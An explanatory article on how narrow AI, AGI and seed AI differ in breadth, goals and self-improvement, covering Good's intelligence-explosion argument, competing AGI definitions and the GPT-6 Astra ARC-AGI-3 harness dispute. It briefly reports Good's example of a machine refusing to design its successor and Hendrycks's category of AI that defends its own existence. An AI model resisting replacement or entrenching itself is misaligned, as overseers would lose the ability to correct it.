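# Narrow AI, artificial general intelligence and seed AI: how goals and self-modification tell them apart

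## Where the three terms come from and what they pick out

A narrow AI is competent in one task or a small set of related tasks, such as playing chess, and people have to redesign it before it can work on anything else. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is competent across most kinds of cognitive task, usually judged against human ability. A seed AI is an initial system that can improve itself repeatedly, with each version better than the last at making improvements.

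Writers often present the three as successive stages. Narrow AI comes first, followed by AGI, which then improves itself until it reaches superintelligence, meaning that it greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, gives a typical version in which piecemeal improvements blur the line between narrow AI and AGI, and many experts expect that machines will be able to set off an accelerating, recursive process once they cross the threshold. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, are more guarded. They argue that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and, if it arrives, a "good chance" that vastly superhuman AI follows.

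A "good chance" is a claim that could turn out false, and the bare ladder hides this. It puts several different properties on one scale, as if a system with more of one must have more of the others. There are really three separate questions to ask about any system:

- *How broad is its competence?* A pocket calculator beats any accountant at arithmetic and can do nothing else. The accountant can also write a letter, calm an angry client and find the fuse box.
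- *Does it pursue goals?* A thermometer only registers the temperature of a room. A thermostat acts on it: open a window in January and the heating comes on.
- *Can it improve itself?* A phone keyboard picks up its owner's slang and surnames, and over the months its guesses get better. (It does not get better at learning, so this is self-improvement but not the recursive kind.)

Goals, breadth and self-modification don't always occur together, even in small cases. The thermostat has a goal of sorts, but it has no breadth and never changes. The keyboard changes itself but stays narrow. A chatbot that answers questions about law, cookery and chemistry, and keeps nothing between conversations, is broad but doesn't improve itself, and people disagree about whether it has goals.

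None of this proves that the properties stay separate in powerful systems. A very broad system might inevitably pursue goals, or any system good enough at programming might soon become broad. But those are claims about how machines work, and they need arguments. The ladder makes them look true by definition. It also has no rung for goals, and it shows a machine that can improve itself as one that will.

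*Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online study guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out that companies already pay more for some machines than for a human worker. If usefulness is the measure, a microscope might count as "super-human", though nobody expects it to have agency.

### Some working vocabulary

Most present AI systems are built around a *model*, a large mathematical function that takes in data (a sentence, a photograph, a chess position) and produces other data (more text, a label, a move). What the function does depends on numbers called *weights*. A large language model has billions of them, and nobody enters them by hand.

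Engineers find the weights by *training* the model. They choose an *objective function*, a formula that scores the model's output. For a language model, the usual starting choice measures how much probability the model gave to the word (or piece of a word) that actually came next in some text. A program then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would improve the score, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Each round replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, L(θ) is the model's error on the current batch of examples, and η is a small step size. ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, so subtracting it moves the weights in the opposite direction.

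An objective function is the formula engineers use to score a model during training, though the word "objective" can make it sound like a goal the model has. The formula shapes what the model learns, much as a marking scheme shapes what a student learns, but a student who passes need not care about marks. After training, the weights remain and the formula is no longer needed. Whether the trained model pursues anything, and whether that resembles what the formula rewarded, are separate questions.

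An *agent* is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome, observes what happens and chooses again. A language model by itself only turns text into text. To make it an agent, developers usually add a *scaffold*, which is ordinary software that gives the model instructions, passes its output to tools such as a web browser or a command line, returns the results, and stores notes for later. The same model can be used in a chatbot that answers one question and in an agent that works on a programming job for hours.

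It matters whether someone is asking about the model or the whole system. Adding a search engine to the scaffold widens what the system can do, and a scaffold that keeps the model working until a test passes makes the system more goal-directed. A system might also improve its performance by rewriting its own scaffold, without changing the model's weights.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea behind seed AI is older than any of the three terms. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Alan Turing as saying in 1951 that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". Turing had in mind machines that learn. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1959) proposed a more specific mechanism. He wrote that a good enough machine could start designing an even better one,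 and that an "explosion" would clearly follow.

The version that everyone quotes is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It takes three steps:

1. Call a machine *ultraintelligent* if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.

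Good concluded from this that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines designing better machines, and that it would leave human intelligence far behind.

The argument depends almost entirely on its definition of the machine. Good's machine is better than everybody at everything, which includes designing machines. That is a much higher bar than most people set for AGI. A system about as capable as an ordinary office worker would fall far short of it, and the argument gives no reason to expect an explosion from such a system. However, the argument relies only on the machine's skill at designing machines. Good assumed broad ability without showing that the process needs it, since steps 2 and 3 would work just as well for a machine that designed superb machines but could not hold a conversation.

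The three steps also don't justify "unquestionably." For an explosion to occur, each new machine has to be better at *designing* machines, and further improvements must not get harder so quickly that the added difficulty cancels the gain. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. An associate editor of the volume added a note in brackets saying that some scientific problems might remain unsolved for a very long time even with a very good artificial intelligence.

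Good's argument establishes that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. But the better machine will exist only if somebody wants it built, and the definition doesn't specify who. In Good's account it is usually people. In the 1962 essay, humans educate the machine, teach it how it was made and then "ask" it for a larger and more economical design. The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, which would give people a very strong reason to want one.

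Good wrote in 1962 that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. His 1965 paper returned to the problem with a story about a machine that refused to design its successor. Letting a machine improve itself solves the problem only if it already wants to be improved, and Good gave no argument that it would.

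Good did not think a machine needed feelings before people could speak of its motivation. He observed that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated. He also treated a machine's aims as something for people to settle separately from its intelligence. In the 1959 report, he wrote that whether the outcome is utopia or extermination depends on how the machines handle the matter, and that it is important to give them the aim of serving human beings. In 1965 he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition would be pointless if high intelligence guaranteed either obedience or rebellion.

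### Strong AI, AGI and seed AI

"Strong AI" was originally a philosophical thesis that John Searle introduced in 1980 in order to attack. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes it as the view that a computer with the right program "really is a mind" and literally understands things. Searle contrasted this with "weak AI", the view that a computer is a useful tool for studying the mind. His well-known counterexample to strong AI was a person who gives sensible answers in Chinese by following rules for manipulating Chinese symbols, without understanding a word.

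In its original sense, strong AI is a claim about whether a program understands, regardless of how many tasks it can do. A program that could only discuss restaurant menus would vindicate the claim if it truly understood them, while one that could do every job in the economy without understanding anything would not. According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, people now sometimes use "strong AI" more or less interchangeably with "AGI" or "human-level AI". *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the Marine Corps University's site, goes further and treats superintelligence, AGI and strong AI as the same thing. When one term covers two levels of capability and a theory about the mind, readers can't tell whether a warning concerns a machine that matches people or one that far surpasses them.

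The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would destabilize relations between military powers. Gubrud was interested in arsenals that could grow without human labour, and he used the phrase for machines that could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. The phrase did not catch on.

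The term came up again, apparently independently, a few years later. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. He thought their provisional title, *Real AI*, was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm about it but liked the alternatives less. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already contrasting "strong AI" with "narrow AI", but Goertzel objected to "strong" because Searle had given it another meaning. Its natural opposite, "weak", also seemed to him an unfair label for a system such as Deep Blue, which was strong at chess.

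Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) used the title of their book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, to name a field. They contrasted it with "narrow AI" research on programs for specific tasks, such as chess, medical diagnosis and driving, and noted that most AI work at the time was of this kind. The contrast is one of breadth, but their loose description of AGI also requires a reasonable degree of "self-understanding and autonomous self-control". So from the start, a system with a very wide range of skills might not have qualified as AGI if it only ever did as it was told.

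"Seed AI" is slightly older than this reintroduction of "AGI". In *Re: seed AI*, a mailing-list message of 26 November, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have invented the term and explained it as an AI that understands and can rewrite its own source code. The term had already spread to a philosophy list, where the man he was answering had seen it months before and taken it for a fashionable name for artificial life.

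In June of the same year, subscribers had discussed "Eliezer's Seed AI concept", and one of them asked what kind of environment such a system would live in, suggesting perhaps a simple simulated world. Yudkowsky replied that AIs were already native to code, a richer environment than any human had seen. On that view, a seed AI's native environment is a single domain, programming. Yet the people who brought the two terms into common use belonged to the same small circle. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) was written for Goertzel and Pennachin's volume while the volume was still titled *Real AI*.

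Later definitions differ on whether a seed AI must be an AGI from the start. The *Seed AI* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion took place, defines a seed AI as an AGI but adds that it would probably begin with minimal intelligence. That is hard to reconcile with an AGI's competence across most kinds of task. AISafety.info requires only enough skill at AI programming to start a process that could lead to superintelligence, and says the system might not be an AGI at first.

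## What separates narrow from general AI

Whether a seed AI has to begin as an AGI depends on how AGI is defined. The leading definitions all require some kind of breadth, and some also require goals, autonomy (working without a person directing each step) or self-knowledge.

These extra conditions can make a disputed claim true by definition. For example, "Any AGI will pursue goals" is a prediction that could fail if AGI is defined only by breadth, but it is automatically true if the definition includes having goals.

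### General intelligence as self-directed learning

Besides self-understanding and autonomous self-control, Goertzel and Pennachin required an AGI to solve many kinds of complex problems in different settings, and to learn to solve new ones it had not known about when it was built. The learning requirement rules out a collection of narrow programs. An engineer could combine a chess program, a tax program and a thousand others to cover a wide variety of problems, but the collection could not handle a new problem that none of its programs was built to solve.

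They gave no test for how much self-understanding is enough. They also disliked "human-level intelligence" as a name for the goal. People are so much better at some tasks than at others that the phrase is hard to apply to a machine with a completely different design.

Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter written for the same book, built in even more. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and general intelligence as the ability to learn anything, at least in principle. The learning has to be:

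- *autonomous*, so that the system picks things up from what it senses and also explores and experiments for itself;
- *goal-directed*, so that it learns what serves its current goals, whether those come from its designers, from a user or from the system itself;
- *adaptive*, so that new knowledge builds on old and the system adjusts when its goals or surroundings change.

On this view, a system that knows little could be more general than one that knows a lot, if it learned better. Generality also comes in degrees. A dog has a fair amount, and an animal with only fixed responses has none.

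Voss pointed out that designing an AI to be general weakens its performance on a specific task. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He argued that, other things being equal, Deep Blue would not have become champion if its designers had also wanted it to learn languages, direct air traffic and diagnose diseases. A sensible engineer would therefore often choose to build a narrow system.

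Voss's proposed AGI was also a seed AI. People would first code the basic skills it needed to acquire knowledge, and eventually it would understand its own design well enough to improve it deliberately. Voss designed the system to combine breadth, goals and self-improvement, so his chapter can't show that a broad system built another way would have goals or improve itself.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

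Shane Legg, who suggested the name "AGI" to Goertzel, later tried to turn general intelligence into a number. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and looked for what they shared. Most described an individual who succeeds at something in surroundings that are partly unfamiliar. Legg and Hutter condensed this into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then wrote it as a formula:

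Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The terms have the following meanings:

- *π* is the agent. It can be any rule that takes the history so far (what the agent has observed, done and received) and gives its next action.
- *μ* is an environment, such as a maze or a card game. It is a rule that gives the agent's next observation and its next *reward*, a number for how well things are going.
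- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
- *V(π, μ)* is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- *K(μ)* is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. A simple environment has a short program.
- *2^(−K(μ))* is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of description halves it.
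- *Υ*, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights are needed because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, almost everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. An examiner would mark 58 wrong, even though there is a polynomial that fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

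A small calculation shows how the formula works. Take only three environments, all based on examples in the paper:

1. *Switching.* The agent has two buttons. In round k it earns 1/2^k if it presses a different button from last time, and otherwise nothing. Since the first round has no "last time", an agent that always switches earns 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on, which adds up to 1/2.
2. *The slide.* In round k the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide and earn 1/2^(k+4), or climb up and earn nothing. After climbing, it slides down in the next round and earns 1/2^k for that round. Resting forever brings in 1/16 altogether. Climbing at every opportunity brings in 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on, or 1/3.
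3. *Chess.* The agent earns 1 for winning a game and otherwise nothing.

One agent, a chess machine, always wins at chess, but in the other two environments it repeats the same action, which on the slide is resting. The other, a small learner, always loses at chess but is assumed to spot both simple patterns immediately, although a real learner would waste the first few rounds. The description lengths below are invented, and 20 bits is far too short for the rules of chess.

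| Environment | Description length | Weight | Chess machine earns | Small learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Slide | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/3 |
| Chess | 20 bits | about 1/1,000,000 | 1 | 0 |

The chess machine scores 1/16 × 1/16 plus about a millionth, or roughly 0.004. The learner scores 1/8 × 1/2 plus 1/16 × 1/3, or roughly 0.083. The learner therefore counts as about 21 times as intelligent, even though it can't win a single game of chess. Legg and Hutter also ranked the real Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well. They noted that Kasparov would still play well if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

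The result depends heavily on the weights. A program's length depends on the programming language, which the theory represents by a chosen "reference machine". If the reference machine had chess as a built-in two-bit instruction and needed 20 bits to describe each of the other two games, the chess machine would score about 0.25 and the learner less than a millionth. Legg and Hutter answer that changing the reference machine alters every K by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for any reasonable machine. But K is in the exponent, so a change of only ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of machine "highly nontrivial".

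K also cannot be calculated exactly, so nobody can work out the true score of any real system. Legg and Hutter accepted this and offered a definition, leaving practical tests for later. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, has the highest possible score.

The formula builds goals into the environment, which supplies the reward, and scores any agent by how much of that reward it collects. The agent can work in any way internally, and could even be a human pressing buttons. A high score therefore shows that a system's actions bring about high reward in many settings, but not that the system represents reward as something to aim for. Legg and Hutter considered the possibility of an intelligent agent with no objective at all, but set it aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. An agent acts without help during the test, but the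 formula doesn't require it to know anything about itself.

### Chollet's objection to measuring skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that most AI tests measure skill at known tasks rather than intelligence. Developers can produce that skill by writing their own knowledge into the program, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by training it on a nearly unlimited number of examples.

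His illustration was a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar one it has stored. With enough examples, it could beat any video game, since a developer can generate as many as needed, but it would still fail in situations unlike its examples. A real system, OpenAI Five, had come close to this. It learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found strategies that reliably beat it. It could also play only a cut-down version, with 16 characters out of more than 100.

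Chollet therefore defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Three things have to be taken into account: how much the system knew beforehand, how much practice it had, and how far the new task was from anything it had met. If two students reach the same standard in Portuguese, one after a month and the other after ten years in Lisbon, the first has shown more of what Chollet was trying to measure. (If the first already spoke Spanish, that counts too.)

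Under this definition, an examiner can supply the tasks, so the system doesn't need goals of its own. The definition doesn't mention autonomy or self-knowledge either, but it does need a stated range of tasks. Chollet disagreed on this point with Legg and Hutter, who summed over everything a computer could simulate. He argued that human intelligence is quite specialised. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules of thumb. A system can be called more or less general only over some stated range of tasks, because the term has no clear meaning without one.

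### Jobs, levels and test scores

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, liked this focus on what a system can do rather than how it works, but saw two problems. Some tasks that require intelligence have no clear price. A machine also produces economic value only once someone deploys it, and its owners might refuse to do so for legal or ethical reasons.

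The words "highly autonomous" also narrow the charter's definition of AGI. Read strictly, they exclude a system that does every job in the economy superbly but stops for human approval at each step.

Morris and colleagues proposed rating performance, generality and autonomy separately. *Performance* compares a system with people who have the relevant skill, so a writing program competes only against people who are fluent in the language. It has five levels above "No AI":

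- *Emerging*: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- *Competent*: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- *Expert*: at or above the 90th percentile
- *Virtuoso*: at or above the 99th percentile
- *Superhuman*: better than everyone

A system's *generality* is "narrow" if it covers a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and "general" if it covers a wide range of non-physical tasks. A general system is rated at the performance level it reaches on most tasks, so a Competent AGI could be superhuman at a few of them.

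*Autonomy* ranges from a human doing everything, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully independent agent. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but people decide which level to use. For example, they could build an AGI and use it only as a consultant.

A general system also has to manage "metacognitive" tasks, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Asking for help at the right moment requires some idea of the limits of one's own abilities, which is a modest kind of self-knowledge, but Morris and colleagues explicitly did not require consciousness. They left open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass, though they expected the share to be very high but short of 100%.

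That gap is what Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to fill. They defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To spell this out they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived by giving people many different tests and seeing which results rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from it and gave each a maximum of 10%, so that a score of 100% means AGI. They then scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

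| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| *Total* | *27%* | *57%* |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Someone who tells it about their novel on Monday has to explain the plot again on Tuesday, unless the surrounding software has saved it. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that a total score can hide such a failure, since a system that can't store new memories could still score 90% by getting full marks for everything else. They also said that other ways of weighting the abilities would be reasonable.

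Goals barely figure in their definition. Planning counts for 1% of the score, and the examiner sets the goal. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the structure of the tests leaves out autonomous agency, and that the definition never states whether performing well when prompted is enough. It does credit the definition with a precise human standard. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), however, finds that existing measures of this kind don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with actual human scores.

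Hendrycks and colleagues list self-improving AI separately from AGI. "Recursive AI" can carry out all of AI research and development without human input and so create much more advanced systems. "Self-Sustaining AI", another separate category, can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. Such systems could come before or after AGI. An AGI score of 100% would therefore not by itself make a machine a seed AI.

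The definitions compare as follows:

| Definition | What makes a system general | Goals | Autonomy | Self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel and Pennachin | Solves varied problems and learns new ones | Not stated | Required | Required |
| Voss | Can in principle learn anything | Required | Required | Needed for the later stage of his design |
| Legg and Hutter | Collects reward across all computable environments | Built into the environments | Acts unaided during the test | Not required |
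| Chollet | Acquires skills efficiently over a stated range | Supplied by the tasks | Not required | Not required |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at most valuable work | Not stated | Required | Not required |
| Morris and colleagues | Reaches a given level on most cognitive tasks | Not required | Rated separately | Some, to know when to ask for help |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matches a well-educated adult in ten abilities | Supplied by the tasks | Not required | Not required |

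### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

Deep Blue is not a general AI under any definition in the table. It played chess better than anyone alive, but it couldn't do anything else unless people redesigned it. It would score close to zero on the tests from Hendrycks and colleagues, which don't include chess. On the levels scheme, it is a "Virtuoso Narrow AI".

DeepMind's AlphaZero is harder to classify. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, without human games to copy. How narrow it is depends on whether we mean the finished chess player or the learning procedure that produced it. The finished player is as narrow as Deep Blue, but the procedure is broader, because engineers could apply it to another board game and get a strong player without writing the strategy themselves.

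Even AlphaZero's learning procedure is a weak candidate for AGI. Someone has to choose the game and supply its rules, so it doesn't learn autonomously in Voss's sense. It also needs an enormous amount of practice, which Chollet counts against it. He wrote in 2019 that he knew of no application of AlphaZero outside board games.

Morris and colleagues also classed AlphaZero as "Superhuman Narrow AI", so a machine that learns three games gets the same generality rating as one that plays a single game. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise Morris and colleagues for treating generality as all or nothing, and propose five levels based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. Their own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), adds that generality alone isn't enough to transform a society; a technology also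 has to keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to further inventions.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Unlike Deep Blue, the large language models of 2026 are competent in more than a small set of related tasks. They write, translate, program and prove theorems. People now disagree about whether they are good enough, reliable enough and quick enough at learning to count as general.

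It came to a head in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, and a test called ARC-AGI-3. The test is a collection of small turn-based games that come with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules, figure out what counts as winning, and then plan how to do it. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is Chollet's idea with people as the yardstick. (Chollet's definition left goals to the examiner, but this test asks the player to discover them.)

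ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two best scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the *harness*, the scaffold that connects a model to a test:

- With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. This harness is the same for every company's models. The model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write for itself.
- With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored 99.9%. This one uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and compresses long histories so that they still fit.

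OpenAI had been complaining about the standard set-up since the summer. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with retained reasoning and compression.

News reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. As The Next Web explained in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the two scores came from different harnesses. The like-for-like comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%, still a large jump. The Next Web admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same mistake.

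The higher score can reasonably be defended, because the people who took the test kept their train of thought from one move to the next. A harness that discards a model's reasoning between moves imposes a handicap that no human player had. In ARC Prize's results, losing track of earlier thoughts seems to have been Astra's main obstacle. With the Standard harness, its score varied between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. With the Provider Adapter, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting.

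The argument for the lower score is that it allows a fair comparison between companies. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its own notes. Hendrycks and colleagues give another reason for caution. They say engineers use a model's strengths to cover for its weaknesses, which can make it look general until the workaround fails. For example, engineers feed a model very long documents because it can't form lasting memories.

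The whole system's 99.9% is the better guide to what OpenAI can put into use, while 62.7% is the better figure for comparing models.

Neither number shows that Astra is an AGI. The most impressive result is its efficiency: with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, in a comparison based on about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected this measure to keep separating people from machines. The result is hard to reconcile with Chollet's 2019 view of trained models as little more than lookup tables. But it counts only Astra's moves inside the games, and Chollet's definition also takes into account what a system has before it starts, which for Astra includes all of its training.

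ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite endings and the real world often has neither. It had said when it launched the test that a top score would not prove AGI. The Next Web reported that ARC Prize did not accept OpenAI's conclusion, and quoted ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop as saying that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Greg Kamradt, also of ARC Prize, praised the model as a "meaningful step change" on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*.

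ARC-AGI-3 could not settle whether Astra is a general AI under most of the other definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues place this kind of puzzle under on-the-spot reasoning, one of their ten abilities. OpenAI's charter defines general AI by most economically valuable work, and winning these games isn't paid work. Voss wanted learning that accumulates, and a score on separate games doesn't show whether Astra kept anything it learned in one game after that game ended. The result bears most directly on definitions like Chollet's, but it covers only part of what he asked for.

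### Why forecasts of AGI disagree

People who agree about every test result can still disagree widely about when AGI arrives. In 2023, two AI researchers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, argued that it already had. They cared most about generality, and GPT-4 and its rivals could discuss a huge range of topics, carry out many kinds of task and pick up new ones from a few examples. Morris and colleagues rated the same generation of models "Emerging", the lowest level of AGI, because they could write a short essay or a simple program competently but weren't reliable enough at most tasks for a higher rating.

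Other definitions of AGI fall at different levels of the same scheme. Morris and colleagues matched Legg's early definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, to their Competent level, set at the median skilled adult. They matched the definition in OpenAI's charter to Virtuoso, two levels higher, set at the top one per cent of skilled adults. Anyone who expects steady progress should therefore expect AGI to arrive later by OpenAI's definition than by Legg's.

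In a hypothetical timeline, machines equal the median professional at all desk work in 2030, reach the top tenth in 2034 and learn to fix a boiler in 2045. Three forecasters could predict all of this correctly and still give 2030, 2034 and 2045 as the date of AGI, because each defines it by a different milestone. The average of their answers, 2036, matches none of the milestones.

A definition can also make the date of AGI depend on a single obstacle. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within the next year, and they listed long-term memory among the problems. Under their definition, a model without long-term memory can't be an AGI however good it becomes at everything else, so any forecast of AGI has to include a forecast about memory. Memory doesn't affect the date if AGI is defined as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig define it.

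When Goertzel and Pennachin informally asked scientists who believed strong AI was possible when it would arrive, serious estimates ranged from five or ten years to centuries. Differing definitions explain only part of that range, which probably also reflects different views about how hard the problem is. We can't tell how much forecasters disagree until they are all forecasting the same event. A usable question has to specify which people the machine must match, on what share of tasks, whether physical work counts, and whether it is enough for the machine to be *able* to do the work.

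### Whether AGI is a useful concept

Some researchers, including Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), would rather abandon AGI as a goal than repair its definition. Their paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, includes a table of definitions that are hard to reconcile. One, from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, requires flexible and general intelligence with roughly human resourcefulness and reliability. Another requires a machine that beats the smartest humans at every human cognitive skill. Two laboratories could therefore both announce that they are "building AGI" while working towards very different machines.

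Chollet had a deeper objection to the goal of building a machine that is intelligent at everything. If intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks, that goal isn't coherent. Someone has to choose the range, and the choice reflects what people value. For example, people notice intelligence in a machine that talks but overlook it in an octopus that changes colour to match a reef. On this view, "general" mostly means "good at the things we care about", and it would be more honest to list those things.

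The usual reply is that vague concepts can still be useful. People use the word "bald" without agreeing on an exact number of hairs. Morris and colleagues compare their levels to the ones used for self-driving cars, which let engineers and regulators discuss partial automation without first agreeing on what a "real" self-driving car is. "AGI" already appears in company missions, predictions and warnings, so refusing to define it would leave those claims in place and make them harder to check. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* similarly argues that without something to measure, researchers can't communicate progress and policymakers can't write good rules. Chollet himself kept a modest version of the goal, a machine that has the same range as human intelligence and generalises as well within it.

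This answers the complaint that the term is too vague to use, but not Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' objection to the goal, because being able to measure general intelligence isn't a reason to build it. A laboratory still has to explain why it wants one machine that can do everything when many narrow ones might cure the same diseases.

A profile of separate abilities also measures a system better than a single label does. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed an AGI score, recommend reporting the full profile alongside it. Two systems can both score 60% even if one can't retain memories from the day before and the other can't process images.

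## What it means for an AI to have goals

A profile of abilities, however detailed, doesn't show what a system will use them for. Two programs could have the same scores in mathematics, memory and vision, yet one might wait for questions while the other worked through the night on a project. People usually describe this by saying that one program has a goal and the other doesn't. They use the phrase for at least four different things:

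- *A training objective.* Engineers used some formula to score the system while they adjusted its weights.
- *Goal-like behaviour.* The system acts as if it were pursuing an outcome, and gets there by different routes from different starting points.
- *A represented goal.* Something inside the system stands for the outcome, and the system chooses actions by predicting which of them would lead to it.
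- *A lasting goal.* The system pursues the same outcome from one task to the next and over long periods, even when its instructions change.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) distinguished goal-like behaviour ("goal-oriented behavior") from represented goals ("goal-oriented cognition"). He imagined an adding machine that wanders about until it meets a number. If it adds 5 to 62 and leaves 67 behind, that proves little, because it might always add 5. But if it then adds 4 to 63 and 2 to 65, the result stays the same although the starting number changes, so an observer can guess that its goal is 67 and predict that it will add 3 to 64.

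For goal-oriented cognition, a machine would need a picture of the world as it is, a picture of the world as it should be, and a way to predict which action would turn the first into the second.

| System | Training objective | Goal-like behaviour | Represented goal | Lasting goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes | Only a temperature setting | Keeps its setting, but has only one task |
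| Chess engine | In some engines | Yes | Yes if it searches ahead, otherwise unclear | Only within chess |
| Chatbot answering one question | Yes | Hard to tell from one answer | Unclear | Perhaps, as a trained habit |
| Agent working for days | Yes | Yes | At least in its written notes | For the length of the job, unclear after that |

The thermostat in Yudkowsky's example turns on the air conditioning at 74 degrees Fahrenheit and the heating at 72, so it steers the room towards 73. It passes the adding-machine test, but it doesn't predict what heating will do, so if an electrician wired it backwards, it would keep heating a hot room.

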